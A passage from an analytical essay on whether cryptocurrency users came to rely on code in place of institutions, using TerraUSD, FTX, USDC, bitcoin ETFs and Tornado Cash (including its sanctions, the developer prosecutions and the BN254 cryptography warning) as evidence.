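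Among holders with similar amounts, those who had used several exchanges or moved tokens between blockchains lost less. Older addresses lost more. Their owners may have been more committed to Terra, or may have remembered that TerraUSD had recovered from an earlier fall. Uhlig (2022), in *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash*, used a model of the crash to infer that most holders waited to redeem until a suspension looked quite likely.

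### How it differed from a bank run

A bank makes loans that last for years but lets depositors withdraw their money at any time. If enough depositors expect the others to leave, each has a reason to leave first, even when the bank is sound. Anchor's depositors had the same reason, and they could also watch one another's withdrawals as they happened, whereas bank customers may not notice withdrawals until a queue forms.

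Governments have two main ways to stop bank runs. Deposit insurance guarantees customers their money, up to a limit, whatever other customers do. A central bank can also act as lender of last resort, providing cash to a sound bank so it doesn't have to sell its assets cheaply. Terra had no deposit insurance, and its nearest thing to a lender of last resort was the Luna Foundation Guard, whose reserve was worth about a seventh of the TerraUSD outstanding. Traders knew roughly how large the reserve was, so they knew that the last people to sell would get nothing from it.

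But a central bank might not have saved Terra either. When depositors leave a bank, its borrowers still owe it money, and a central bank can lend against those debts. Apart from the reserve, TerraUSD was backed only by Luna, which was worth little if people stopped using Terra. It was like a bank that could repay its depositors only by printing new shares in itself. The lack of public protection better explains why small holders lost so much than why the system failed. Insurance could have repaid them, but the insurer would have taken the loss.

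Earlier research on banks found that depositors with connections to bank staff tend to lose less in a run. On Terra, prices and large withdrawals were public, so nobody needed such connections. Small holders still did much worse, probably because few of them had the time or skill to follow the data.

### The hidden rescue of May 2021

Terraform had itself secretly acted as a lender of last resort a year earlier. On 19 May 2021, after China announced a crackdown on cryptocurrencies, Luna fell from $16 to $4. TerraUSD fell below 92 cents over the following days and then returned to a dollar. Kwon presented the recovery as proof that the algorithm could restore the price on its own.

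The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave a different account when it sued Kwon and Terraform in February 2023. It alleged that a trading firm had restored the price by buying TerraUSD under an arrangement with Terraform, and had received tokens at a steep discount in return. Fortune (2023) reported that court filings identified the firm as Jump Trading, of Chicago, and put its purchases at more than 62 million TerraUSD. According to cryptonewz (2023), Kwon's lawyers denied that these purchases had restored the price and blamed short sellers for the 2022 collapse.

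The blockchain data support the SEC's account. Liu and colleagues found that four addresses together bought 135 million TerraUSD during the episode, and that Terraform made nearly all of the redemptions. Terraform presumably kept the new Luna instead of selling it, which would have prevented a death spiral. It could afford this because only 2 to 2.5 billion TerraUSD existed. The market was about nine times larger by May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025).

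On 5 April 2024, after a nine-day civil trial, a New York jury took less than two hours to find Terraform and Kwon liable for fraud. It found that they had misled investors about TerraUSD's stability and had falsely claimed that Chai, a Korean payment app, processed its payments on Terra. That June, Terraform and Kwon agreed to pay more than $4.5 billion, according to the SEC's *Terraform and Kwon to Pay $4.5 Billion Following Fraud Verdict* (2024). But Terraform was already bankrupt, and the SEC spoke of returning hundreds of millions of dollars to investors. In December, a Jump subsidiary agreed to pay about $123 million over its 2021 purchases of TerraUSD, without admitting or denying the findings, according to The Block's *SEC fines Jump Trading subsidiary $123 million for propping up TerraUSD stablecoin* (2024).

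The criminal case removed most of the remaining doubt about 2021. Montenegro arrested Kwon in March 2023 for using a false passport and extradited him to the United States at the end of 2024. In August 2025 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiracy to commit fraud. On 11 December, Judge Paul Engelmayer sentenced him to 15 years in prison, calling his crimes "a fraud of epic generational scale" (Bloomberg Law, *Do Kwon Gets 15 Years for $40 Billion Terraform Fraud*, 2025). Prosecutors also said that Kwon had controlled the supposedly independent Luna Foundation Guard and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars from it (*Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*).

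### What TerraUSD's holders relied on

TerraUSD recovered in 2021 because people secretly rescued it. Holders saw it fail and then recover, apparently without help from a bank or government, which looked like good evidence for the algorithm. The episode doesn't show that confidence in code survived a failure, because holders did not know that the code had failed to fix the problem.

Those holders depended on Kwon, but many of them did not trust him in the strict sense, because nobody can consciously accept a risk that someone else is concealing. By 2022, however, the Luna Foundation Guard's reserve was public, and anyone who counted on it was relying on the people who would decide when to spend it. Other depositors had found an account that paid 19.5% and may have thought about neither the algorithm nor its managers. Nobody surveyed them, and the blockchain does not record what they believed.

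The smart contract kept creating Luna as programmed while Luna's price collapsed, but it could not create demand for Luna. The code could be trusted to give TerraUSD holders a dollar's worth of Luna at the latest quoted price, less fees, but holders wanted something they could sell for a dollar.

After the collapse, some investors tried to hold people and companies responsible. Jump Trading must face most of the claims in a proposed class action, according to Law360's *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*. CoinLab's *Judge Tosses TerraUSD Holder's Class Action Against Coinbase* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a TerraUSD holder's suit against the exchange in November 2026, partly because the risks had been disclosed.

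### DAI and the charge of bad design

A supporter of stablecoins could answer that Terra was a bad design with a dishonest founder, and that its failure is weak evidence about code in general. This objection is serious because DAI, a stablecoin on Ethereum, is over-collateralised, meaning that borrowers create it by locking up other assets worth more than the DAI they receive.

Suppose a borrower must lock up $150 of ether to create 100 DAI. If ether falls by a fifth, the collateral is worth $120, and the smart contract can sell enough of it to repay the debt. The DAI is short of backing only if ether falls by more than a third before the sale goes through. Ether also has many uses besides backing DAI, so a rush out of DAI would not by itself destroy the value of the collateral. A rush to redeem TerraUSD, however, reduced the value of the token that holders received in exchange.

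Terra's failure does not condemn every stablecoin that runs on code, and it is even weaker evidence against Bitcoin, which promises no fixed price. But it gives reason to doubt that users can tell a good design from a bad one. Deposits in Anchor stayed in the billions even though anyone could inspect Terra's rules and subsidies, and people had been warning for months that Anchor's rate could not last. Liu and colleagues think the system was so complex that even insiders struggled to see how much risk had built up.

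*Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) examined transfers to and from Austrian cryptocurrency companies and found no uniform move into other stablecoins after the crash. The clearest change was that institutions both deposited and withdrew more bitcoin. Transfers don't reveal motives, but if everyone had blamed only TerraUSD's design, one would expect a more uniform move to better-backed stablecoins.

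DAI's history also weakens the objection. Liu and colleagues note that its price often strayed from a dollar until its backing included stablecoins that companies support with traditional assets. They mention this only in a footnote and don't say how far the price strayed. If they are right, DAI became steadier partly by relying on the companies that issued those stablecoins, and on the banks and governments behind the companies' reserves.

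## FTX, USDC and bitcoin funds: reliance on companies and regulators

Like DAI's users, many owners of bitcoin and ether ended up depending on companies, because they left their coins at exchanges. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, failed in November 2022, while the blockchains it used kept working normally. Customers of other exchanges could see what had happened and were free to move their coins to private wallets. Their response is useful evidence of whether people would rather rely on code than on companies.

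### How customers' money reached Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried opened FTX with two colleagues in May 2019. He already owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that became FTX's main market maker, always ready to buy or sell. FTX's terms of service said that customers kept ownership of their coins and that FTX would not lend them out. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that he gave Alameda billions of dollars of customers' money anyway, in two ways.

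One way customers' money reached Alameda was through ordinary banks. Customers who wanted to deposit dollars sent them to accounts that Alameda controlled, some in the name of a subsidiary whose website did not mention Alameda. FTX credited the customers' balances, and Alameda spent the money. By 2022 Alameda owed more than $8 billion for these deposits. FTX's records listed the debt under an internal account that did not name Alameda, and later under one that Bankman-Fried called "the weird Korean account", according to the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2022).

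The other route was through FTX's software. FTX let customers borrow against collateral, and a program called the risk engine automatically sold a borrower's holdings if the collateral fell too low. On Bankman-Fried's instructions, programmers exempted Alameda from these sales. They also gave its account a setting labelled "allow negative", which let its balance fall below zero, and raised its credit limit to tens of billions of dollars. Alameda could therefore withdraw other customers' coins. It took billions in mid-2022, when falling prices led its lenders to demand repayment.

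Bankman-Fried had presented the risk engine as a reason to rely on FTX. In December 2021 he told a congressional committee that FTX applied "a robust, consistent risk framework" to everyone, unlike the opaque private deals that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Some customers may have believed that an algorithm was protecting them. But the code ran on FTX's private computers, so outsiders could not read it or notice the exception. Because FTX could secretly change the code, relying on it meant relying on the company.

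### FTT and the run on withdrawals

Alameda's collateral consisted largely of FTT, a token FTX had created. FTT gave its owners discounts on trading fees but no share in FTX's revenue, ownership or decisions, as *FTX Collapse* (2022) explains. FTX spent a third of its trading revenue on buying FTT and destroying it, which supported the price. Alameda had probably paid nothing for its FTT, but valued it at the full market price and borrowed against it. Alameda and FTX owned most of the supply, so they could have sold only a small part of their holdings at that price. FTT's value, like Luna's, depended on confidence in the system the token was supposed to support.

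On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets consisted of FTT. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said Binance would sell its FTT, worth more than $500 million. Alameda publicly offered to buy all of it at $22 a token, but the price kept falling and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. According to the SEC, they withdrew about $5 billion in a single day.

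According to the CFTC, FTX's executives knew by late on 7 November that they could not pay everyone. That day Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November, and FTT lost about 80% of its value. Binance agreed to buy FTX but backed out a day later. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

*FTX Collapse* calls loss of confidence the essence of the company's distress. That would fairly describe a run on a sound bank, but FTX had promised not to lend out its customers' coins. If it had kept the coins, it could have returned them all, even if every customer had tried to withdraw at once.

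### What the bankruptcy recovered

FTX's new managers found about $2.7 billion of customer assets against $11.6 billion owed to customers, according to ABI's *FTX Says $8.9 Billion in Customer Funds Are Missing*. Hill (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX had a gargantuan $7 billion hole*, gives a smaller gap of $6.8 billion because it counts assets across the whole group, including Alameda.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon (ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026)).

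Customers recovered much more than the early figures suggested. The managers sold the group's investments, some of which had risen in value, and reclaimed money paid out before the collapse. The news site Unchained reported that by the fifth round of payments, on 31 July 2026, customers with the smallest claims were due a total of 120% of their claims and other customers 105%.

These percentages refer to dollars at November 2022 prices. Axios' *FTX plans to repay customers "in full." Here’s why they still lose* (2024) calculated what a customer with one bitcoin would receive under the repayment plan that FTX's managers published in May 2024. She belonged to the small-claims group, for customers with no more than $50,000 on the exchange, who made up 98% of all customers by FTX's count. She would receive $21,903 for a claim of $18,562, but a bitcoin then cost $61,923, so her payment would have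 bought about a third of one. A bankruptcy court would see her as a creditor who had got back more than she was owed, even though she had lost most of a bitcoin that FTX had said belonged to her.

An earlier exchange, Mt. Gox in Tokyo, had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. It went bankrupt in February 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, though it later found about 200,000 of them in an old wallet. Its creditors persuaded a Japanese court to let them receive part of their claims in bitcoin instead of in yen at the 2014 price. They received the first coins ten years after the bankruptcy, when bitcoin was worth about a hundred times its 2014 price.

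In both cases, customers got money back because courts could seize assets and decide who was owed what. Someone who loses the key to a private wallet has no such remedy.

### Holding one's own keys

Bitcoin's supporters see FTX and Mt. Gox as failures of people and as a reason to use the technology properly. Their slogan is "not your keys, not your coins". Anyone who kept their bitcoin in their own wallet in November 2022 may have seen its price fall, but Bankman-Fried could not lend it to Alameda. *Decentralizing Custodial Wallets with MFKDF* (2023) makes the technical version of this argument, that a custodian changes whom users have to trust and so defeats many of the benefits of a decentralised system.

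This argument defends Bitcoin's protocol well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that code can replace institutions. It applies only to people who can look after their own keys, and many prefer not to. Custodians are easier to use, work from any device and can restore access for someone who forgets a password. Most people also use them to exchange ordinary money for coins. The protocol's independence from companies protects few people if most owners want to use a company anyway.

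FTX's failure gave owners a strong reason to stop leaving their coins with companies. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* examined Austrian cryptocurrency companies and found that accounts resembling those of ordinary customers withdrew more after 8 November, especially in bitcoin and ether. This is consistent with a move to private wallets, but the customers may also have sent some of their coins to other exchanges. Institutions, however, made large deposits at the same companies in the same period, perhaps to move coins away from exchanges they considered riskier. Higher withdrawals in the weeks after a crash also do not show where the coins were a year later.

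Other researchers have looked at decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts that let people trade directly from their own wallets. *On The Quality Of Cryptocurrency Markets* (2021), in a later revision, compared daily trading on two ordinary exchanges, Binance and Kraken, with trading on Uniswap, a decentralised one, before FTX's bankruptcy and in the two months after it. The method, difference-in-differences, estimates:

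δ = (*U*₁ − *U*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

Here *U* is average daily trading on Uniswap, *C* is the same for the ordinary exchanges, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the bankruptcy. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both kinds of exchange equally, such as a general fall in interest.

Trading fell sharply on Binance and Kraken and held steady on Uniswap, so δ was positive. The paper concludes that users reacted to the danger of leaving coins with a company. That is plausible, but δ could be positive even if nobody moved to Uniswap. If trading on the ordinary exchanges fell by $3 billion a day because people stopped trading, and trading on Uniswap didn't change, the estimate would still be +$3 billion. The method also assumes that the two kinds of exchange would otherwise have followed the same trend, which may not hold because they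 attract different customers. And trading volume doesn't measure where people keep their savings.

*Trust Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Markets* (2024) uses flows of money instead. It subtracts daily deposits at three decentralised exchanges from those at Coinbase, OKX and Binance, and interprets a positive result as heightened trust in custodians. This is hard to defend as a measure of trust. The figure rises when a frightened owner sends her bitcoin to Coinbase to sell it, and because it counts only deposits, it doesn't change when a customer withdraws everything to a private wallet.

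Company-run exchanges kept their lead over decentralised ones. In mid-2023, seven months after FTX failed, the three largest together handled nearly $20 billion of trades a day, which *Decentralizing Custodial Wallets with MFKDF* describes as orders of magnitude more than the largest decentralised exchanges. Some customers evidently responded to FTX's failure by moving their coins to their own wallets, but there was no general shift away from companies.

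### Proof of reserves

After FTX collapsed, several exchanges tried to reassure customers by publishing "proof of reserves", cryptographic evidence that they held the coins they claimed. An exchange can sign a message with the private key of each of its addresses. Anyone can then check the signatures and add up the coins at those addresses on the blockchain, without asking the exchange for its accounts.

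This shows what an exchange has but not what it owes. If *R* is its reserves, *C* is what it owes customers and *D* is its other debts, the exchange is solvent only if:

*R* ≥ *C* + *D*

The signatures establish *R*, or at least show that the exchange could use those keys that day, but it might have borrowed the coins that morning.

An exchange can give evidence of *C* by publishing a total that customers help to check. It computes a digest of each customer's account and balance, then combines the digests in pairs while adding up the balances, and repeats this until one digest and one total remain. Each customer receives the few digests and subtotals needed to trace her balance to the published total, which takes about 20 steps if there are a million customers. A customer who was left out can prove it, but nobody else will notice if she never checks.

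FTX's "allow negative" setting shows how such a total could mislead. Suppose three customers have 2, 3 and 5 bitcoins at an exchange, and a trading firm has borrowed 8 of the 10 and withdrawn them. If the exchange lists the firm as a fourth customer with a balance of −8, the balances add up to 2, the number of coins still there. The exchange appears fully backed, but the three customers can recover all their coins only if the firm repays its loan. A sound scheme must therefore reject negative balances.

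No scheme of this kind reveals *D*, because bank loans and promises made in private contracts do not appear on the blockchain. An auditor could look for such debts, but that requires trusting the auditor. FTX's audited accounts did not mention Alameda's line of credit.

### USDC's weekend below a dollar

USDC is a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle, which promised to redeem tokens for dollars. Unlike TerraUSD, it had a reserve of cash and US government debt worth about a dollar for every token. In March 2023 the risk to USDC came from a bank.

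Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Circle announced that night that the bank held $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion reserve. US deposit insurance covered only the first $250,000. By Saturday USDC was trading below 88 cents.

If Circle had lost the entire deposit, it would still have had $36.7 billion to back 40 billion tokens, or about 92 cents each. The price fell further because holders could not get their money straight away. Circle needed banks to pay out dollars, and the banks were closed for the weekend. The tokens still traded day and night, but anyone who wanted cash sooner had to find a buyer, who might reasonably worry about what else Circle had not yet disclosed. DAI also fell to around 90 cents, because USDC by then made up a large part of its backing.

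On Sunday evening the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer announced that the bank's depositors would have access to all their money on Monday, including amounts above the insurance limit. USDC returned to almost exactly a dollar within a day.

The smart contract that transfers USDC worked all weekend, but it could not replace money missing from a bank. Holders regained confidence because three public authorities had promised to protect Circle's deposit. DAI recovered for the same reason, although no government appears in its own rules. The rescue was more complete than any in Bitcoin's history, and it provides little evidence about whether confidence in code survives without institutions.

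### Regulated ways to own bitcoin and digital dollars

Since then, people have gained more regulated ways to use cryptocurrency, with fewer decisions to make about keys. In January 2024 the SEC approved exchange-traded funds that own bitcoin. An investor buys shares through an ordinary stockbroker, the fund owns the coins, and a custodian, usually the exchange Coinbase, guards the keys. The investor does not use a wallet and can sell her shares for dollars but cannot exchange them for the fund's bitcoin.

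By the end of 2025, the American funds owned about 1.3 million bitcoins and publicly traded companies owned about 1.1 million, together roughly an eighth of all bitcoins in existence. Exchanges held another estimated 2.5 million to 3 million. The estimates differ because analysts have to infer which addresses belong to an exchange.

Investors have since withdrawn money from the funds. *U.S. Spot Bitcoin ETFs Shed $1.64 Billion in Thanksgiving Week* (2026) puts net withdrawals in November 2026 at about $5.78 billion, the most in any month and 28% above the previous record, set that June. The investors received dollars, so these withdrawals were not a move towards private wallets. Some may have used the money to buy bitcoins of their own, but most probably just wanted less exposure to bitcoin's price.

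Stablecoins have come under more formal regulation. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires American issuers to back each token with cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets, and to tell holders how to redeem it. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued detailed rules on reserves, redemption, audits, custody and capital, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). The rules take effect on 18 January 2027 and also cover some foreign issuers. Deposit insurance does not protect stablecoin holders themselves, so they still depend on the issuer to keep a proper reserve and on a supervisor to notice if it does not.

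Stablecoins in circulation totalled $283.62 billion on 27 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion*, 2026). The total had fallen by $14.8 billion in November, the steepest monthly drop since TerraUSD collapsed, and was on course for its first annual decline since 2023 (CoinLab, *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023*, 2026).

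Almost all of this money depends on companies. EconoTimes' *Tether and USD Coin Represent 84.67% of Stablecoin Market Value* (2026) gives these figures for 17 October:

| Stablecoin | In circulation | Share of all stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | $183.4 billion | 60.6% |
| USDC | $72.7 billion | 24.0% |
| Sky Dollar | $6.9 billion | 2.3% |
| All others | $39.5 billion | 13.1% |

Sky Dollar is DAI's successor, from the same project. After TerraUSD collapsed, holders who wanted a stablecoin without a company behind it could have chosen one of these better-backed designs, but few did. Holders also did not simply choose the most closely regulated company. Tether's issuer is based in El Salvador and for years disclosed less about its reserves than Circle, which issues USDC. Yet Tether grew during 2023 while USDC shrank, quite possibly because USDC's links to American banks had just frightened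 its holders.

### Which way reliance has moved

These figures are hard to reconcile with a general movement of trust from institutions to code. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, owners had seen a custodian lose billions of dollars, and some moved their coins to private wallets, which were cheap and available to anyone with a phone. Yet fourteen months later, investors began putting tens of billions of dollars into funds that rely on a broker, a fund manager, a custodian and the SEC, and that cannot give them coins to hold.

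Trust may have had little to do with many of these choices. Americans can hold fund shares in a retirement account, where gains can grow untaxed, and an heir can find the shares in a brokerage statement. Many pension funds and advisers can buy shares but have no practical way to keep a private key safe. A person could think Bitcoin's code more reliable than any bank and still buy the fund for one of these reasons. Others may leave coins on an exchange because moving them is a nuisance.

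Tax also gives early owners a reason not to switch to funds. An American who sells bitcoin bought years ago to buy fund shares usually owes tax on the whole gain. So the money in the funds probably came mostly from new buyers, and the funds' growth does not mean that people who used to hold their own keys lost faith in doing so. Most bitcoin is still outside funds, companies and exchanges, but nobody knows how much of it belongs to committed users, how much to other custodians, and how much to people who lost their keys.

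The new buyers also rely on code. Fund investors expect their shares to hold their value only if Bitcoin's rules keep limiting the supply and its signatures keep preventing theft, and stablecoin users need a blockchain to make each payment. But they rely on the code through companies, and most of them would turn to a company, a regulator or a court if something went wrong. The typical buyer since 2024 therefore relies on code in addition to all the same institutions as before.

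## Tornado Cash: a program that nobody can change

FTX could take its customers' coins because insiders controlled the software that guarded them. By contrast, the developers of Tornado Cash, an Ethereum service that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of a payment, gave up the power to change the smart contracts that hold users' money. For more than six years this kept deposits safe from insiders and out of reach of officials, but in December 2026 it also meant nobody could repair the contracts.

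### Withdrawing without revealing the deposit

Ethereum's record is public, so an employer who pays Ana in ether can see what else she does with that address. Dechert's *Tornado Watch* explains that experts can often identify people by studying the connections between their transactions. Tornado Cash breaks the visible connection by letting many people pay into a common pool and later withdraw to new addresses.

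Each of the four ether pools accepts deposits of a single size: 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether. If people could deposit any amount, an observer could match a deposit of 3.7 ether to a withdrawal of 3.7 ether. Suppose Ana uses the 1-ether pool. Her software picks two long random numbers, *n* and *s*, and computes a digest of them with a hash function *H*:

*C* = *H*(*n*, *s*)

Ana sends her ether and *C* to the contract, which adds *C* to a public list. She keeps *n* and *s*, which make up her deposit note. Anyone who has the note can withdraw the money.

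Some weeks later, Ana wants the ether at a new address. Her software sends the contract *N* = *H*(*n*) and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the sender knows two numbers whose combined digest is on the list, and that *N* is the digest of the first number, without revealing anything else. The contract checks the proof, makes sure nobody has used *N* before, and pays out one ether. Ana can't withdraw twice, because the same deposit always produces the same *N*. Nobody can work back from *N* to *n*, so *N* doesn't show which entry on the list is hers. If the list has 5,000 entries, an observer with no other clue has a 1 in 5,000 chance of guessing correctly.

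Observers often have other clues, such as a withdrawal a few minutes after a deposit. Ana's new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's fee, so she may use a relayer, someone who submits the withdrawal for her and keeps a small share of it. The proof specifies the recipient, so the relayer cannot redirect the money.

The contract pays anyone whose proof passes the check, so the whole pool is safe only if nobody can produce a passing proof for a deposit they never made. That depends on the mathematics of an elliptic curve called BN254, a different curve from the one used for ordinary Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures.

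### Giving up the administrator's key

In the first version, from 2019, the developers could replace the part of the contract that checks proofs. This let them correct mistakes, but it also let them, or anyone who stole their key, install a check that approved false withdrawals.

Tornado Cash's developers gave up their power to change the program in May 2020. The proof system needed a set of starting numbers, and anyone who knew all the secrets used to produce them could forge proofs. The developers therefore invited the public to help produce the numbers, and each of the 1,114 contributions added a new secret. If even one contributor destroyed their secret, nobody could recover the full set. The developers installed the resulting numbers and then permanently gave up the administrator's key. Users still had to trust that at least one contributor had been honest, but this required much less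 trust than relying on a single administrator.

Afterwards, nobody at Tornado Cash could have given a favoured customer an "allow negative" setting like Alameda's. The developers could not freeze a deposit or hand one over, even if a court or a kidnapper demanded it. They also could not help someone who had lost a deposit note, or keep stolen money out.

Even immutable contracts depend on the people who run Ethereum, who could change them through a hard fork, as they did for The DAO. To do so, they would have to persuade most of Ethereum's users.

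### Sanctions against a program

On 8 August 2022 the US government put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. U.S. Treasury (2022) objected that the service mixed users' money without trying to find out where it came from, and that thieves commonly used such mixers after large thefts. According to Tapscott (2022), the listing covered the website and the associated Ethereum addresses, and Treasury estimated that criminals had laundered $7 billion through the service. That is close to the total amount that had ever passed through it, including lawful money. Prosecutors later put the laundered amount at more than $1 billion.

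The pools kept working because nobody could switch them off, but the sanctions had a large effect on the people around them. Protos' *Tornado Cash funds ‘at risk’ after hacker injects malicious code* reports that the funds in Tornado Cash fell by half within a month. Circle, which controls the USDC contract, froze the USDC held at the sanctioned addresses. *Treasury’s clumsy approach to Tornado.cash is a threat to the future* (2022), a statement from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, cites reports that contributors had lost their accounts on GitHub, where they shared the code. The proofs were as sound as before the sanctions, but users left because an institution had changed the legal risk, and immutable code could not protect them from that.

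Six users sued Treasury with the support of the exchange Coinbase. On 26 November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour. The law lets the president block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The judges reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can keep others out. Not even the developers could keep anyone out of the immutable pools, so nobody could own them and Treasury could not block them. The judges also rejected Treasury's alternative argument that the programs were legally contracts or services. They accepted that criminals' use of such software was a real problem, but said Congress would have to change the law.

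Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 (Stone, 2026, *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?*), and a court in Texas later barred the department from enforcing the old sanctions. Laundering money through the service is still a crime.

Supporters of immutable code can fairly count this as a success, because the developers' decision to give up control put the pools outside a sanctions law written for things that people own. But the protection came from judges interpreting a statute that Congress could rewrite. Americans who wanted to use the pools lawfully had to wait more than two years for an institution to let them. The ruling also has little bearing on programs that somebody can still change.

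### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Officials could still prosecute the people who wrote the code. Dutch police arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, within days of the sanctions, and a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024, a verdict he appealed. The court held him responsible for what the software did, although he could no longer alter the pools.

US prosecutors charged two of the founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* gives the offence as conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. In the sanctions charge, prosecutors allege that Storm kept operating the service after August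 2022, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

The dispute centres on the word "operating". Storm's lawyers argue that Tornado Cash did not transmit anybody's funds and that publishing open code is not the same as providing a service (Blockworks, *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial*). Their argument fits the pools well, since users move their own money by sending instructions to a contract, but it fits the rest of the project less well because the founders ran a website that most users relied on and could have changed how it worked.

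Storm asked the judge in September 2025 to acquit him despite the verdict. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that she heard arguments in April 2026 but had not ruled by late August, when she set a retrial on the two undecided charges for 26 April 2027. Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison. His lawyers have cited a recent Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. Storm also complains of a double standard, because Chainalysis, a company that helped the government trace transactions for the case, had earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. As of 5 December 2026, Stone could find no pardon for any of the developers.

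### The parts that people could change

Tornado Cash also had a governance contract, separate from the pools, that let owners of a token called TORN vote on the project's funds, its relayers and the code that routed users to the pools. They could approve new code for these purposes, but they had no power over the ether pools.

In May 2023 an attacker took control of the governance contract. The attacker submitted a proposal, claiming it worked like one voters had already approved, and the voters passed it. Unlock Blockchain reported that the code contained an extra function, which the attacker used to create enough fake votes to outvote everyone else. The attacker could then withdraw the TORN tokens that voters had locked up and interfere with the routing code. They quickly sold 10,000 of the tokens.

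Anyone could have inspected the code throughout the vote, but most voters probably relied on the description, much as The DAO's investors had relied on its website. Cointelegraph quoted a developer who was looking for programmers to save the project and for a contact at Binance, because "this exchange has more tokens than the attacker". Although the project was designed to need no company, the developer wanted one to outvote the attacker. Before the end of the month, the attacker proposed handing control back, and the proposal passed.

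The governance contract had no control over the main ether pools, so Unlock Blockchain's claim that the attacker could drain all the ether from the pool was wrong about them. If TORN owners had been able to upgrade those pools, the attacker could have used the fake votes to take the deposits, so immutability very likely saved users hundreds of millions of dollars that week.

Unchangeable contracts did not protect users from a tampered website. *Tornado Cash users' funds at risk due to malicious code* (Cybersecurity Help, 2024) reports that in February 2024 a community member found malicious code in some versions of the user interface, apparently from someone posing as a Tornado Cash developer. The code secretly copied users' deposit notes and sent them elsewhere. The recipient could then withdraw the money, because the pool contracts do not check whether the person using a note is its owner.

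### The warning about BN254

The most serious threat to the pools was a reported weakness in BN254, the elliptic curve their cryptographic proofs rely on. On 6 December 2026 Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, wrote that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against attackers with ordinary computers. They did not say what the weakness was or how much it would cost to exploit.

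Molly White, who catalogues cryptocurrency failures on the website Web3 is Going Just Great, quotes a separate post in which Drake saw a "material chance" that someone could drain Tornado Cash with a single forged proof. He thought the computing would cost far less than the pools held. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not affected, as Abrams (2026) also reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*.

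White estimates the money at risk at about $491 million in Tornado Cash, $87 million in Railgun and $9 million in Privacy Pools, two other privacy tools that use BN254. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) cites a lower figure for Tornado Cash from The Block, about $444 million for the 306,483 ether in the four pools. It puts Railgun higher, at about $100 million. White links to a copy of the data site DefiLlama from 28 November, when prices were different, and DefiLlama may also count tokens other than ether. The ether pools alone held more than twice the SEC's valuation of what The DAO's investors paid in.

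Outsiders cannot easily judge how practical an attack would be. Drake wrote that people should "assume it is cooked", meaning that attacks are within reach of "well-resourced adversaries". That is advice about what to plan for, whereas "material chance" is an estimate, and the attack could still fail or cost too much. CoinLab's report describes no actual attack.

Cryptographers had known for years that BN254 was weaker than its designers intended. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of an earlier audit of another project, explains that better methods had reduced the estimated work of breaking it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰². The privacy currency Zcash had switched to a different curve for this reason. But 2¹⁰² steps (about 5 × 10³⁰) would still take about 160 years on a machine that performed 10²¹ steps a second, roughly the combined guessing rate of all Bitcoin miners in 2025. If an attack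 costing much less than $444 million is possible, the researchers must know of a method far more powerful than the published ones.

The foundation may well have been right to keep the details secret, since publishing them could have helped thieves. It is also unlikely to have raised a false alarm out of hostility to Tornado Cash. It had supported Storm's defence and, after the verdict, offered to match up to $500,000 in further donations, according to The Block's *Ethereum Foundation pledges to match up to $500,000 in donations* (2025). But this support does not show whether the mathematics is correct.

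### Leaving a pool that nobody can repair

Because nobody could patch the contracts, the foundation told users to withdraw over the coming weeks, but added "do not panic and do not rush". It advised them to send each withdrawal to a fresh address. Someone who had made seven deposits in one afternoon would give herself away by sending seven withdrawals to the same address. It also warned users never to share a deposit note and to beware of fake recovery services, a danger after the tampering of 2024.

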